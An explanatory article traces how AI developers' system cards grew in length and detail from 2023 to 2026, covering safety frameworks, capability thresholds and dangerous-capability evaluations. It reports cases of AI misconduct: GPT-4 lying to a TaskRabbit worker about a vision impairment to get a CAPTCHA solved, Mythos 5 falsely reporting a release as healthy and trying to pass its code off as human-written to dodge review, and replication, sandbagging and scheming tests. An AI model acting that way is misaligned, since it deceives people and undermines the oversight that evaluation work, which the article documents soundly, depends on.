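# How frontier AI system cards grew in length and detail, 2023 to 2026

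## What a system card is and how its length is measured

A system card is a document that an AI developer writes about its own new model, describing how it tested the model, what risks it found and what it did about them. The developer publishes the card at or near the model's release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish one with most major models. Part of the card usually assesses dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or to do much of the work of AI research on its own. In 2023, the cards were tens of pages long. Some are now more than three hundred pages long, while other developers have kept their cards short, published them late or not published them at all.

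Developers describe system cards in slightly different terms. OpenAI calls its July 2026 card for the GPT-5.6 models a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce their safety risks before deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the decision to release it. In both cards, the developer is reporting on its own models. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its card in-house, but outside groups, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran some. OpenAI also includes outside findings in its cards "where possible and relevant", according to its answers in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

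Customers, researchers and officials have reasons to read system cards, and a few outsiders read every major one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz opens his coverage of each new frontier model with a post on its card. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he warned that because the card was 319 pages long, he would gloss over whatever had not changed much.

### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. Its template has nine headings, from basic details and intended use through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues were worried that models make more errors for some groups than for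 others. Commercial face-recognition systems had worked badly on darker-skinned women, and people found out only after the systems were in use. Model cards were therefore meant to report accuracy by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups. The intended readers included software developers, policymakers, and people affected by a model who might want a remedy.

The paper's two sample cards describe a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Neither program needed to be assessed for whether it could help build a weapon, and the template has no section for such an assessment. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2019 form, when used for general-purpose models, has a heading for ethics but no dedicated structure for safety tests and risk assessments. The form also does not require developers to state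 which benchmark, prompts and scoring method they used for each capability they tested.

The word "system" reflects an argument Meta made in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), that a model card describes only part of a product because products usually combine several models with other software. The same image classifier can help remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another. Meta's pilot card explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, made the same distinction in *AI System Disclosures* (2024), where a model card covers a model and a system card covers a whole AI system, often made of several models.

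OpenAI took up the label in 2022 for its image generator DALL·E 2, and the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) links to that earlier card. OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card* in March 2023. In a footnote, OpenAI credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration and explains that it often looks at the whole system, which includes the use policies, access controls and abuse monitoring around the model as well as the model itself. The *GPT-4 System Card* still covered bias and false statements, but added weapons, cybersecurity and whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

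Since then the label has become much less informative. Anthropic's documentation site lists its system cards under the heading "Model cards". *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), a newsletter article from the AI Research Center, proposes distinguishing the documents by what they describe, but concedes that "system card" is not a standardized term and that a model card can be long. It is simpler to classify them by function. A document about a model's testing and risks that the developer publishes at or near release serves as a system card, whatever its title.

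### Why the cards contain tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers run the tests reported in system cards mostly because they promised to in their safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds.

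A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has two thresholds for biological and chemical threats. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 would have given. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a threat without a human. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing one that reaches Critical.

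The company therefore promises to take certain steps first if the model has certain capabilities. It has to test the model to know whether it has them, and publish the results so that outsiders can check whether it kept the promise. Anthropic's policy commits it to both. Some of this is no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that includes how they define and assess thresholds. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

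The verdict in a dangerous-capability section is often only a sentence or two long, and the rest of the section supports it. For example, OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and judges that none reaches High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not as able to replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon.

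### The parts of an evaluation entry

The section consists largely of entries, one per test or group of tests. Here is an invented one, for a model called Heron:

> The threat is that a person with little training uses Heron to break into a company's network. The developer built 40 practice networks, each with one hidden file to steal. It gave standard hacking tools to a version of Heron that does not refuse harmful requests, and let the model try each network ten times. Heron reached the file at least once on 22 networks. Professional testers, with eight hours per network, reached it on 31, and the developer's previous model reached it on 9. The developer concludes that Heron is below its High threshold for cyberattacks.

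The threat comes first because readers need to understand it before they can judge how well a test represents it. Tests are stand-ins because no one will run Heron against a real company.

The next item is elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts that bring out a model's full ability. If Heron has a 10% chance of breaking into a certain network on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of getting in at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A reader who does not know the number of tries therefore cannot interpret the score.

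Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model that declines to help with a harmful task gets a low score even if it could do the task well. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse. Anthropic took several of its biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only version, and notes that even this version occasionally refused. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's review include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities.

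A score can be a curve instead of a single number. In its preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plots performance against reasoning effort. Scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. Heron's 22 out of 40 would be alarming if professionals scored 12, but less so if they scored 40. The score people get on the same test is called a human baseline. A developer can also run an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help to how well others do it without.

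The conclusion depends on the developer's judgment. The Heron entry doesn't explain why 22 networks is below the threshold, or whether 30 would have been above it. A developer can partly fix this by stating in advance what score would count as a warning.

In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic counts any score at or above the experts' average of 0.221 as notable on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, and the earlier Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic weighed this result with others, which were mixed. On a test of designing DNA fragments that slip past the screening done by gene-synthesis companies, the model met all five criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic doubts that this test reveals much about whether the designs would work biologically, and plans to drop it. It concluded from all the evidence that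 the model "may cross" the threshold for known weapons.

Real entries often lack some of these parts. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside testers, on how much they disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers examined, 1.15 for how they did it, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid them. These scores measure only disclosure, so a report on a badly designed test could get full marks if it disclosed enough.

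### Why page counts mislead, and what to count

The simplest way to measure the growth of system cards is to compare their last page numbers, though these sometimes overstate a card's length. OpenAI also printed the GPT-4 card at the back of a longer technical report, where it starts on page 41.

More often, the page count is correct but comparing it with another card's is misleading, because one card may cover several models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a card, but they are the same trained model with different safeguards, so many tests had to be run only once. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna also share a card, but they are three models with different capability profiles. Dividing each card's page count by the number of names on its cover would wrongly treat these two cases alike.

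Some cards are web pages, which have no page count until someone prints them, and the count then depends on the font and margins. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site lists system cards alongside addenda and updates, many of them for variants of an earlier model. The updates also rely on earlier documents. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT‑5.2, is short partly because it refers readers to two previous cards for most of OpenAI's approach to safety.

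Anthropic divides its material between a system card for each model and an occasional risk report, which covers all its models together and discusses the safeguards in depth. A card can therefore be brief on a subject that the latest risk report covers at length. Anthropic also states that it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, and may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. Judging whether a developer now discloses less requires checking these companion documents as well as the system cards.

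Developers also revise cards after release, so a page count needs a date or version. For example, the changelog in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes one substantive correction to the summary, which had described alignment risk (the risk of harm from the model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low" where the body of the card had "very low".

Alignment tests, the model's possible welfare, and benchmarks for tasks such as coding and office work fill more than half of the Mythos 5.1 card's roughly 210 pages, judging by its contents list. A developer could double the length of such a card by expanding these sections, without adding anything about weapons.

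Using three measures together avoids most of these problems. Total pages is the length of the whole document, including appendices. Dangerous-capability pages are the pages anywhere in the document that report tests for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, along with the reasoning about thresholds. The share is dangerous-capability pages divided by total pages.

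The second measure takes some judgment about which pages to count. The Mythos 5.1 card puts its cyber tests in a separate chapter from the one on Anthropic's scaling policy, and that chapter also covers how well the safeguards hold up. The card has about 36 dangerous-capability pages (a sixth of its length) without the safeguards material and about 43 (a fifth) with it. The benchmarks at the back include protein design and organic chemistry, which bear on biological and chemical risk even though Anthropic presents them as useful skills. Differences of a few pages between two cards therefore mean little. The share can also fall when a developer adds pages on other subjects, even if the section on dangerous capabilities has grown.

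## The first reports, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI's GPT-4 card, from March 2023, is 60 pages long, and references and appendices fill about half of it. Five or six pages deal with dangerous capabilities. The card lists twelve kinds of risk, including privacy, economic effects and people trusting the model too much.

### Expert red teaming of GPT-4

Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields ranging from law and education to chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk. They did red teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would to find its flaws. Many of the findings in the card concern an early version of GPT-4 with few safeguards. OpenAI used it for much the same reason that developers now test helpful-only models.

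The experts tested whether GPT-4 could give useful information to someone seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put a set of questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and finished their research faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was GPT-4's ability to quickly find obscure public information and explain it to a non-expert. OpenAI expected people without scientific training to benefit most. But many answers were wrong or too vague to use, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors. The experts could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances, although it readily reworked some existing ones.

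The comparison with search engines is the closest thing in the card to an uplift trial, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of questions, the number of testers or the average time saved. Testers saved "several hours" in some cases, but a typical question might have gone only slightly faster. OpenAI also chose the testers for their experience in these fields, but drew a conclusion about people who have none.

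Outside cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities if the code fit in its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), but that it was bad at writing attacks to exploit them. It drafted realistic phishing emails when a tester supplied background on the target. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for scouting a network, breaking in or moving around inside it.

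One tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database, a synthesis planner and a tool for checking chemical catalogues, then asked it for a compound similar to a leukemia drug. GPT-4 found alternatives that were for sale. When the tester tried to order one, the supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, but the parcel came to the tester's home, and OpenAI did not know why. The drug was a harmless example, but OpenAI warned that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

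Most of the numbers in the GPT-4 system card are about harms other than weapons and hacking. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. For weapons and hacking, the card gives the experts' impressions. OpenAI acknowledged how much these depended on whom it had asked. Most of its testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and it thought its way of finding them favored the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

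### The 2023 replication test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, ran the most structured dangerous-capability test in the card. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, meaning acquire resources and copy itself without human help. It put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

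The tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces on the current server and getting people to do small jobs. In one case, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked if it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

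ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, and OpenAI summarized the result as "probably not yet capable". But ARC had tested several earlier versions rather than the one OpenAI released, and it could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task). The released version had a longer context window and was better at solving some problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would still need to test the released version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

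By its own standard, OpenAI released GPT-4 before it had a reliable answer. The test is decent evidence that the earlier versions couldn't replicate with the simple tools ARC gave them, though the card doesn't give the number of attempts or successes for any task. OpenAI also didn't specify a result that would have delayed the release. Near the end of the card, OpenAI recommends requiring assurance of safety above a "safety critical threshold", but doesn't define the threshold.

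### Claude 2 and a separate report on biology

Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023. The company described its *Model Card and Evaluations for Claude Models* as a model card together with results from safety, alignment and capability tests. The launch post, *Claude 2* (2023), reports one safety result, that Claude 2 was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses to a large set of harmful prompts.

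This measures how the model behaves, and the launch post has nothing on how much it knew about making biological weapons.

Anthropic had been studying that question, however, and published its findings two weeks later in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Over six months, it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tried to get harmful biological information out of its model. They used a secure interface without the monitoring applied to the public version, and learned to "jailbreak" the model, or bypass its refusals. They found that models could sometimes give accurate, detailed answers at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied, but not in all. The experts also saw signs that larger models were more capable.

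Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up someone trying to misuse biology, and could let them do things they could not do with the internet alone. It thought both effects were probably small at the time but growing fast, and that the risk could become real within two to three years. It also found that changes in training and filters on the model's output reduced the danger, and had already applied both to its public model.

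This warning was stronger than OpenAI's in March and harder to check. Anthropic wrote that it had developed quantitative tests with the experts, but it published no scores from them. It called the details highly sensitive and instead briefed governments and other AI developers on them. Some of this secrecy was justified, because a list of the questions the model helped with most would tell an attacker what to ask. Publishing the scores without the questions would have revealed much less.

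Anthropic disclosed some other testing in a sentence or two. Its *Red teaming and model evaluations* said that ARC had evaluated its systems and that the company had contracted with a third party to look for misuse relevant to national security. *Model reporting and information sharing* promised a model card with every future model release and pointed to the Claude 2 card as an example. For Claude 2.1, Anthropic added an appendix to that card with a few updated honesty tests, explaining that the model was not a new base model.

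The July post also called for repeated experiments to measure how much faster someone could get to a harmful result with a language model than with a search engine. By this measure, a dangerous-looking answer matters little if it is easy to find online. OpenAI adopted a similar principle for its biological research. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* acknowledged evidence that testers could get models like GPT-4 to share information related to biological threats, and proposed to measure how much the models helped beyond the resources people already had.

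### Claude 3 and thresholds set in advance

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024) is more than thirty pages long, but only about three of those pages report tests for catastrophic risk. OpenAI had devoted more space to the subject a year earlier. But Anthropic's three pages contain much more that a reader can check, because Anthropic specified which results would have counted as a warning.

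By then, Anthropic had adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model at ASL-3 needed stronger security and safeguards than one at ASL-2. The policy's appendices describe evaluations for ASL-3, and Anthropic based its replication tasks for Claude 3 on the ones in the policy's first version. Anthropic tested a version of Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the three models, that refused less often than the public one.

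| Area | What would have counted as a warning | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | The model passes at least half of five tasks, succeeding on one attempt in ten or better | The model failed at least three of the five |
| Biology | People below expert level gain more than 25% in accuracy over using Google alone, or the model improves by 25% over Claude 2.1 on one of two question sets | A "minor uplift" in people's accuracy without safeguards and no change with them; no 25% jump on either question set |
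| Cyberattacks | The model succeeds at least once in five attempts in two of six classes of expert task, and security researchers see expert-level intuition in its work | The model scored 30% on one task, and the researchers were not concerned |

Anthropic classified all three Claude 3 models as ASL-2.

The replication tasks included stealing customers' access keys from a service like Anthropic's, planting a hidden backdoor in an open-source language model and writing a simple worm that spreads between undefended machines. With five tasks, a model had to pass three to reach the threshold of half. A model that failed three could have passed two, one short of the threshold, so the count alone is weak support for Anthropic's description of Opus as "clearly below" it. The details are more convincing. The success Anthropic describes is on a simplified version of one task, setting up a fake copy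 of its service. Opus did not have to register a misspelled web address or put the copy online there. On the backdoor task, Opus got an open-source model running and fine-tuned a smaller one, but couldn't fix the errors that came up when it trained the full-sized model on several processors.

The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time is more likely than not to fail five attempts in a row. Anthropic sometimes made fewer than ten attempts when the model repeatedly failed to make meaningful progress. Stopping early seems reasonable when a model is stuck on the first step, but much less so when it nearly succeeds.

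For biology, Anthropic published the threshold but not the number of people in its uplift trial or the size of the "minor" gain, so readers can't tell how close the model came to the threshold. The threshold is also ambiguous, because a 25% increase from a score of 40% could mean 50% (a quarter more) or 65% (25 percentage points more). In the trial, people who used the model without safeguards were somewhat more accurate and took less time than people with only internet search, while those who used it with safeguards were neither more accurate nor faster.

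Anthropic had set the biology threshold low on purpose. Crossing it would have led to discussions with experts and a close reading of the transcripts to decide whether the risk was real or the threshold too cautious. A low threshold also leaves some room for error in the tests, and there were signs of error. Opus did worse than Claude 2.1 on some experimental tests of biological design, although it was more capable overall. Anthropic suspected that it had not drawn out Opus's full abilities.

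The cyber result depended more on judgement. Opus scored 30% on one vulnerability-finding task, above the required 20%, but the threshold called for such results in two classes. Anthropic put more weight on its advisers' reading of the transcripts. Opus had needed substantial hints, and the task assumed that the attacker had already reached the difficult last step. Opus made no meaningful progress on any of the cyber tests without hints, though with detailed ones it often wrote an attack that was a few corrections away from working. Anthropic thought that better prompting and fine-tuning might solve some of the remaining problems, and conceded that its results did "not comprehensively rule out risk".

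Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in June 2024 and outperformed Claude 3 Opus on all the standard benchmarks Anthropic reported in reasoning, coding and question answering. Anthropic considered the model an evolution of the Claude 3 family, so it published the *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* instead of a new card. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the addendum a "mini model card". The post welcomed the UK AI Safety Institute's testing of a near-final model before release, but inferred that the institute had only shallow access, since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned more. That inference could be wrong, because it rests on Anthropic having named the tester without describing the access.

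### GPT-4o, o1 and ratings by category

OpenAI had also adopted a safety framework by the time it published the *GPT-4o System Card* in August 2024. The card is more than twenty pages long. Most of it is about the risks of a model that can talk, such as imitating a user's voice, and about seven pages cover the framework tests and the work of two outside evaluators.

The framework at the time had four levels (low, medium, high and critical) and four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. OpenAI would not deploy a model rated high until safeguards had lowered the rating to medium.

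GPT-4o's overall rating was medium, entirely because of persuasion. OpenAI measured how far articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o changed people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. The AI versions were not more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, which was just enough for a medium rating on text persuasion. GPT-4o was rated low in every other category, including weapons and hacking, which the overall rating did not show.

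The separate ratings came with test results. For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 tasks from hacking competitions, in which the goal is to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. With ten attempts per task, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. It often began with a sensible strategy but failed to switch when that strategy didn't work. These results are much more informative than the GPT-4 card, which reported that the model was bad at writing attacks without giving the number it tried to write.

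In the biology test, experts and novices answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly assigned them to use the internet, GPT-4o or a special version that did not refuse. It showed the pass rates in a chart and concluded that GPT-4o did not help enough to reach the medium risk threshold. GPT-4o also scored 69% on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, based on its most common answer to each question in ten tries. OpenAI gave no human baseline for this score in the text.

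GPT-4o's autonomy results look inconsistent because OpenAI scored the tests differently. The model failed all 100 trials on replication tasks and all ten on machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, but it got 95% on coding questions from OpenAI's research interviews. The 95% counts a question as solved if the model gets it right at least once in 100 tries. A model with a 3% chance of solving each question on each try would score about 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). GPT-4o solved 19% of a set of real software problems with one try at each.

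OpenAI also read some of the replication attempts by hand and found a few that had passed the automatic grader without completing the task. In one, GPT-4o set up a web server without the required language model running behind it.

Anthropic had published its thresholds for Claude 3 but few exact scores. OpenAI reported many scores in the GPT-4o card, but for hacking, biology and autonomy it did not give the score that would have made the model a medium risk. For each of these, it stated in one sentence that the model fell short of that level.

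METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, tested GPT-4o after OpenAI had released the text version, so their results could not have affected the decision to release it. METR ran the model on 86 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, compared it with people working under various time limits, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo tested for the skills a model would need to scheme, which Apollo defined as gaming the mechanisms people use to oversee the model. Apollo considered catastrophic scheming unlikely, partly because GPT-4o was weak at reasoning about itself and others when it had to act on that reasoning.

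Later in 2024, OpenAI gave its o1 models a higher rating for biology. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reports medium ratings for CBRN and persuasion, and low ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It rated the risk no higher than medium because such experts already know a lot and it judged that non-experts could not use the models to create a threat.

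OpenAI was still using the same scorecard for o3-mini in 2025, and would deploy a model only if it was rated medium or lower. Its judgement about what non-experts could do with o1 could therefore affect whether it deployed that model.

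## The cards that passed a hundred pages, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's card for Claude 4, from May 2025, is 122 pages long. The Claude 3 card, a little over a year older, had more than thirty pages, about three of which reported tests for catastrophic risk. The Claude 4 card has 36 pages on such risks, including cyberattacks, which is about twelve times as many in a card three or four times as long.

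After Claude 4, the rest of the card grew faster. The table includes tests of the cyber safeguards because Anthropic reports them alongside its tests of cyber skill. The figure for Fable 5 excludes five pages on alignment risk in the same chapter as the weapons tests.

| System card | Published | Total pages | Dangerous-capability pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 122 | 36 | 30% |
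| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 147 | 39 | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 | 49 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | about 210 | about 43 | about 20% |

Anthropic's Opus cards grew steadily over the same period. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* describes that model's card as a 150-page book. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) puts the Opus 4.6 card at 212 pages, and allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* puts the Opus 4.7 card at 232. The Opus 4.8 card, from May 2026, has 244 pages.

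### Where the new pages went

The card for Sonnet 4.5 is 25 pages longer than the one for Claude 4. Its alignment assessment, which covers whether the model deceives people or otherwise acts against their intentions, grew by more than that, from about 29 pages to 65. The pages on dangerous capabilities grew by only three, to 39, of which 25 cover the evaluations in Anthropic's safety framework and 14 cover cyber. The rest of the card shrank from 57 pages to 43. One subsection of the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic studied the model's internal activity instead of its answers, is 26 pages long, a page longer than the entire chapter on the safety framework.

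The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026. Going by its contents list, Anthropic's Fable 5 card is 172 pages longer than the Sonnet 4.5 card. Benchmarks for ordinary skills such as coding and office work, which had no chapter in the Sonnet 4.5 card, account for 56 of the extra pages. Alignment and honesty account for another 50, and the model's possible welfare for 25. A new appendix, mostly detailed results from interviews with the model about its welfare, takes up 13. Dangerous capabilities account for ten, or about 6% of the growth.

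Some of the other new pages are relevant to weapons and hacking. About six report checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. If a model sandbags a weapons test, its low score doesn't show that it lacks the ability. Another five pages cover skills in the life sciences. Counting both brings the dangerous-capability total to about 60 pages, still less than a fifth of the card.

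The next card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, was about a third shorter. Its dangerous-capability pages fell by only about an eighth, so their share of the card rose. Most of the cut came from other subjects, which had also caused most of the earlier growth. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, still treated a card of more than 200 pages as normal.

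### OpenAI's shorter cards

OpenAI's cards grew much less. Its July 2026 card for the GPT-5.6 models has 77 pages, compared with 60 for the GPT-4 card three years earlier. Mowshowitz had just read Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 when GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and in *GPT 5.5* he called OpenAI's card "stingy" by comparison.

OpenAI expanded some of the same subjects as Anthropic, though. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the dangerous-capability section starts on page 71. Of the 70 pages before it, 23 cover alignment and 28 cover monitorability, or how well people and other programs can catch a model misbehaving, for example by reading its written reasoning.

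Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine developers, lists the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words. Word counts don't depend on fonts and margins as page counts do, but they still need a date because a card can change after publication. OpenAI published this one on September 3, 2026, and by the end of the month had added appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on its always-on agents, called dots.

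In November, OpenAI moved the dangerous-capability section of its GPT-6.2 card close to the front. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), biological capabilities take up 16 pages, from 7 to 22. Anthropic's Fable 5 card also has 16 pages on chemical and biological tests, though the comparison is rough because the two companies lay out their pages differently. The Fable 5 card runs to 319 pages, but not because it covers biology at much greater length than OpenAI's card does.

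### New tests for higher thresholds

The dangerous-capability sections changed more than their page counts suggest, because the developers moved on to harder tests as their models improved.

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, covers replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic explains that reaching CB-2 would mean a well-resourced team using the model could do the whole job, from designing a weapon to using it, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

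By then, Anthropic was already treating its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities and applying the corresponding safeguards, so further CB-1 tests were unlikely to change that decision. The Fable 5 card has about three pages on automated tests for CB-1 and about seven on those for CB-2. The CB-2 tests measure research skill. One tests how well the model can predict the properties of RNA sequences and design new ones. Another tests whether it can predict which altered versions of a virus shell used in gene therapy will still package genetic material.

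OpenAI had also started treating models as past High, the lower of its biological thresholds. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports that OpenAI decided in July 2025 to treat that product as High in biology and chemistry, and activated the matching safeguards. By November 2026, OpenAI was dividing its biology tests into groups. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for tests used to assess High capabilities, tests used to assess Critical ones, and "additional informational assessments". This is an improvement for readers, who can now see which scores counted towards the rating.

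Turner picked out three biology tests in the GPT-6.2 card that were new to him, all labelled exploratory:

- Bio-Probe measures whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support.
- EUREKA-Bench measures whether it can invent new methods for making predictions in computational biology. OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately.
- A test by an outside group, Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own, using harmless organisms.

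Bio-Probe uses 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. With only 21 results, a modest difference between two models could easily be luck. If OpenAI scored each prediction as right or wrong, someone flipping a coin would get at least 14 right about one time in ten.

Anthropic's cyber chapter shrank from 14 pages for Sonnet 4.5 to 12 for Fable 5, and four of those 12 are about safeguards. The results became more alarming over the same period. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at skills such as writing working attacks, though only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

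GPT-6 Astra then became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Showing that a model can do something may take fewer pages than showing that it can't, because one convincing success proves the ability, while a failure leaves open whether better prompting would have worked.

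Anthropic's Fable 5 card has about 17 pages on automated AI research, of which about eight describe particular cases and about three report tests with set tasks. In five of the cases, Mythos 5 did worse than a competent human researcher would have. In one, it reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. In another, it tried to claim that its code came from a person so that it could avoid a second review. In four other cases, the model helped Anthropic's staff, for example by translating prompts for safety tests.

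These examples are easier to understand than benchmark scores, and they prove that the model has certain faults. But Anthropic selected them, and a reader can't tell from five failures whether the model fails like this every hour or once a month.

### Outside testers

METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI released the text version. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were giving outside groups access before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the groups that tested Opus 5.5 early. In the Fable 5 card, METR's findings on AI research take up about a page, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests of cyber skill take up about two. Anthropic says it considers outside testers' findings when it assesses risks and decides whether to launch a model.

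METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and gave the model five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

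METR did this work without pay. It drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

On AI research, Anthropic concludes in the Opus 5.5 card that the model is far from able to replace the company's scientists and engineers. It writes that outside testing by METR was consistent with this conclusion. METR's findings lend it some support but do not confirm it, because METR did not try to check whether the model crossed any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

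Outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra led to a change in the model's safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it got access to the model on October 26 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

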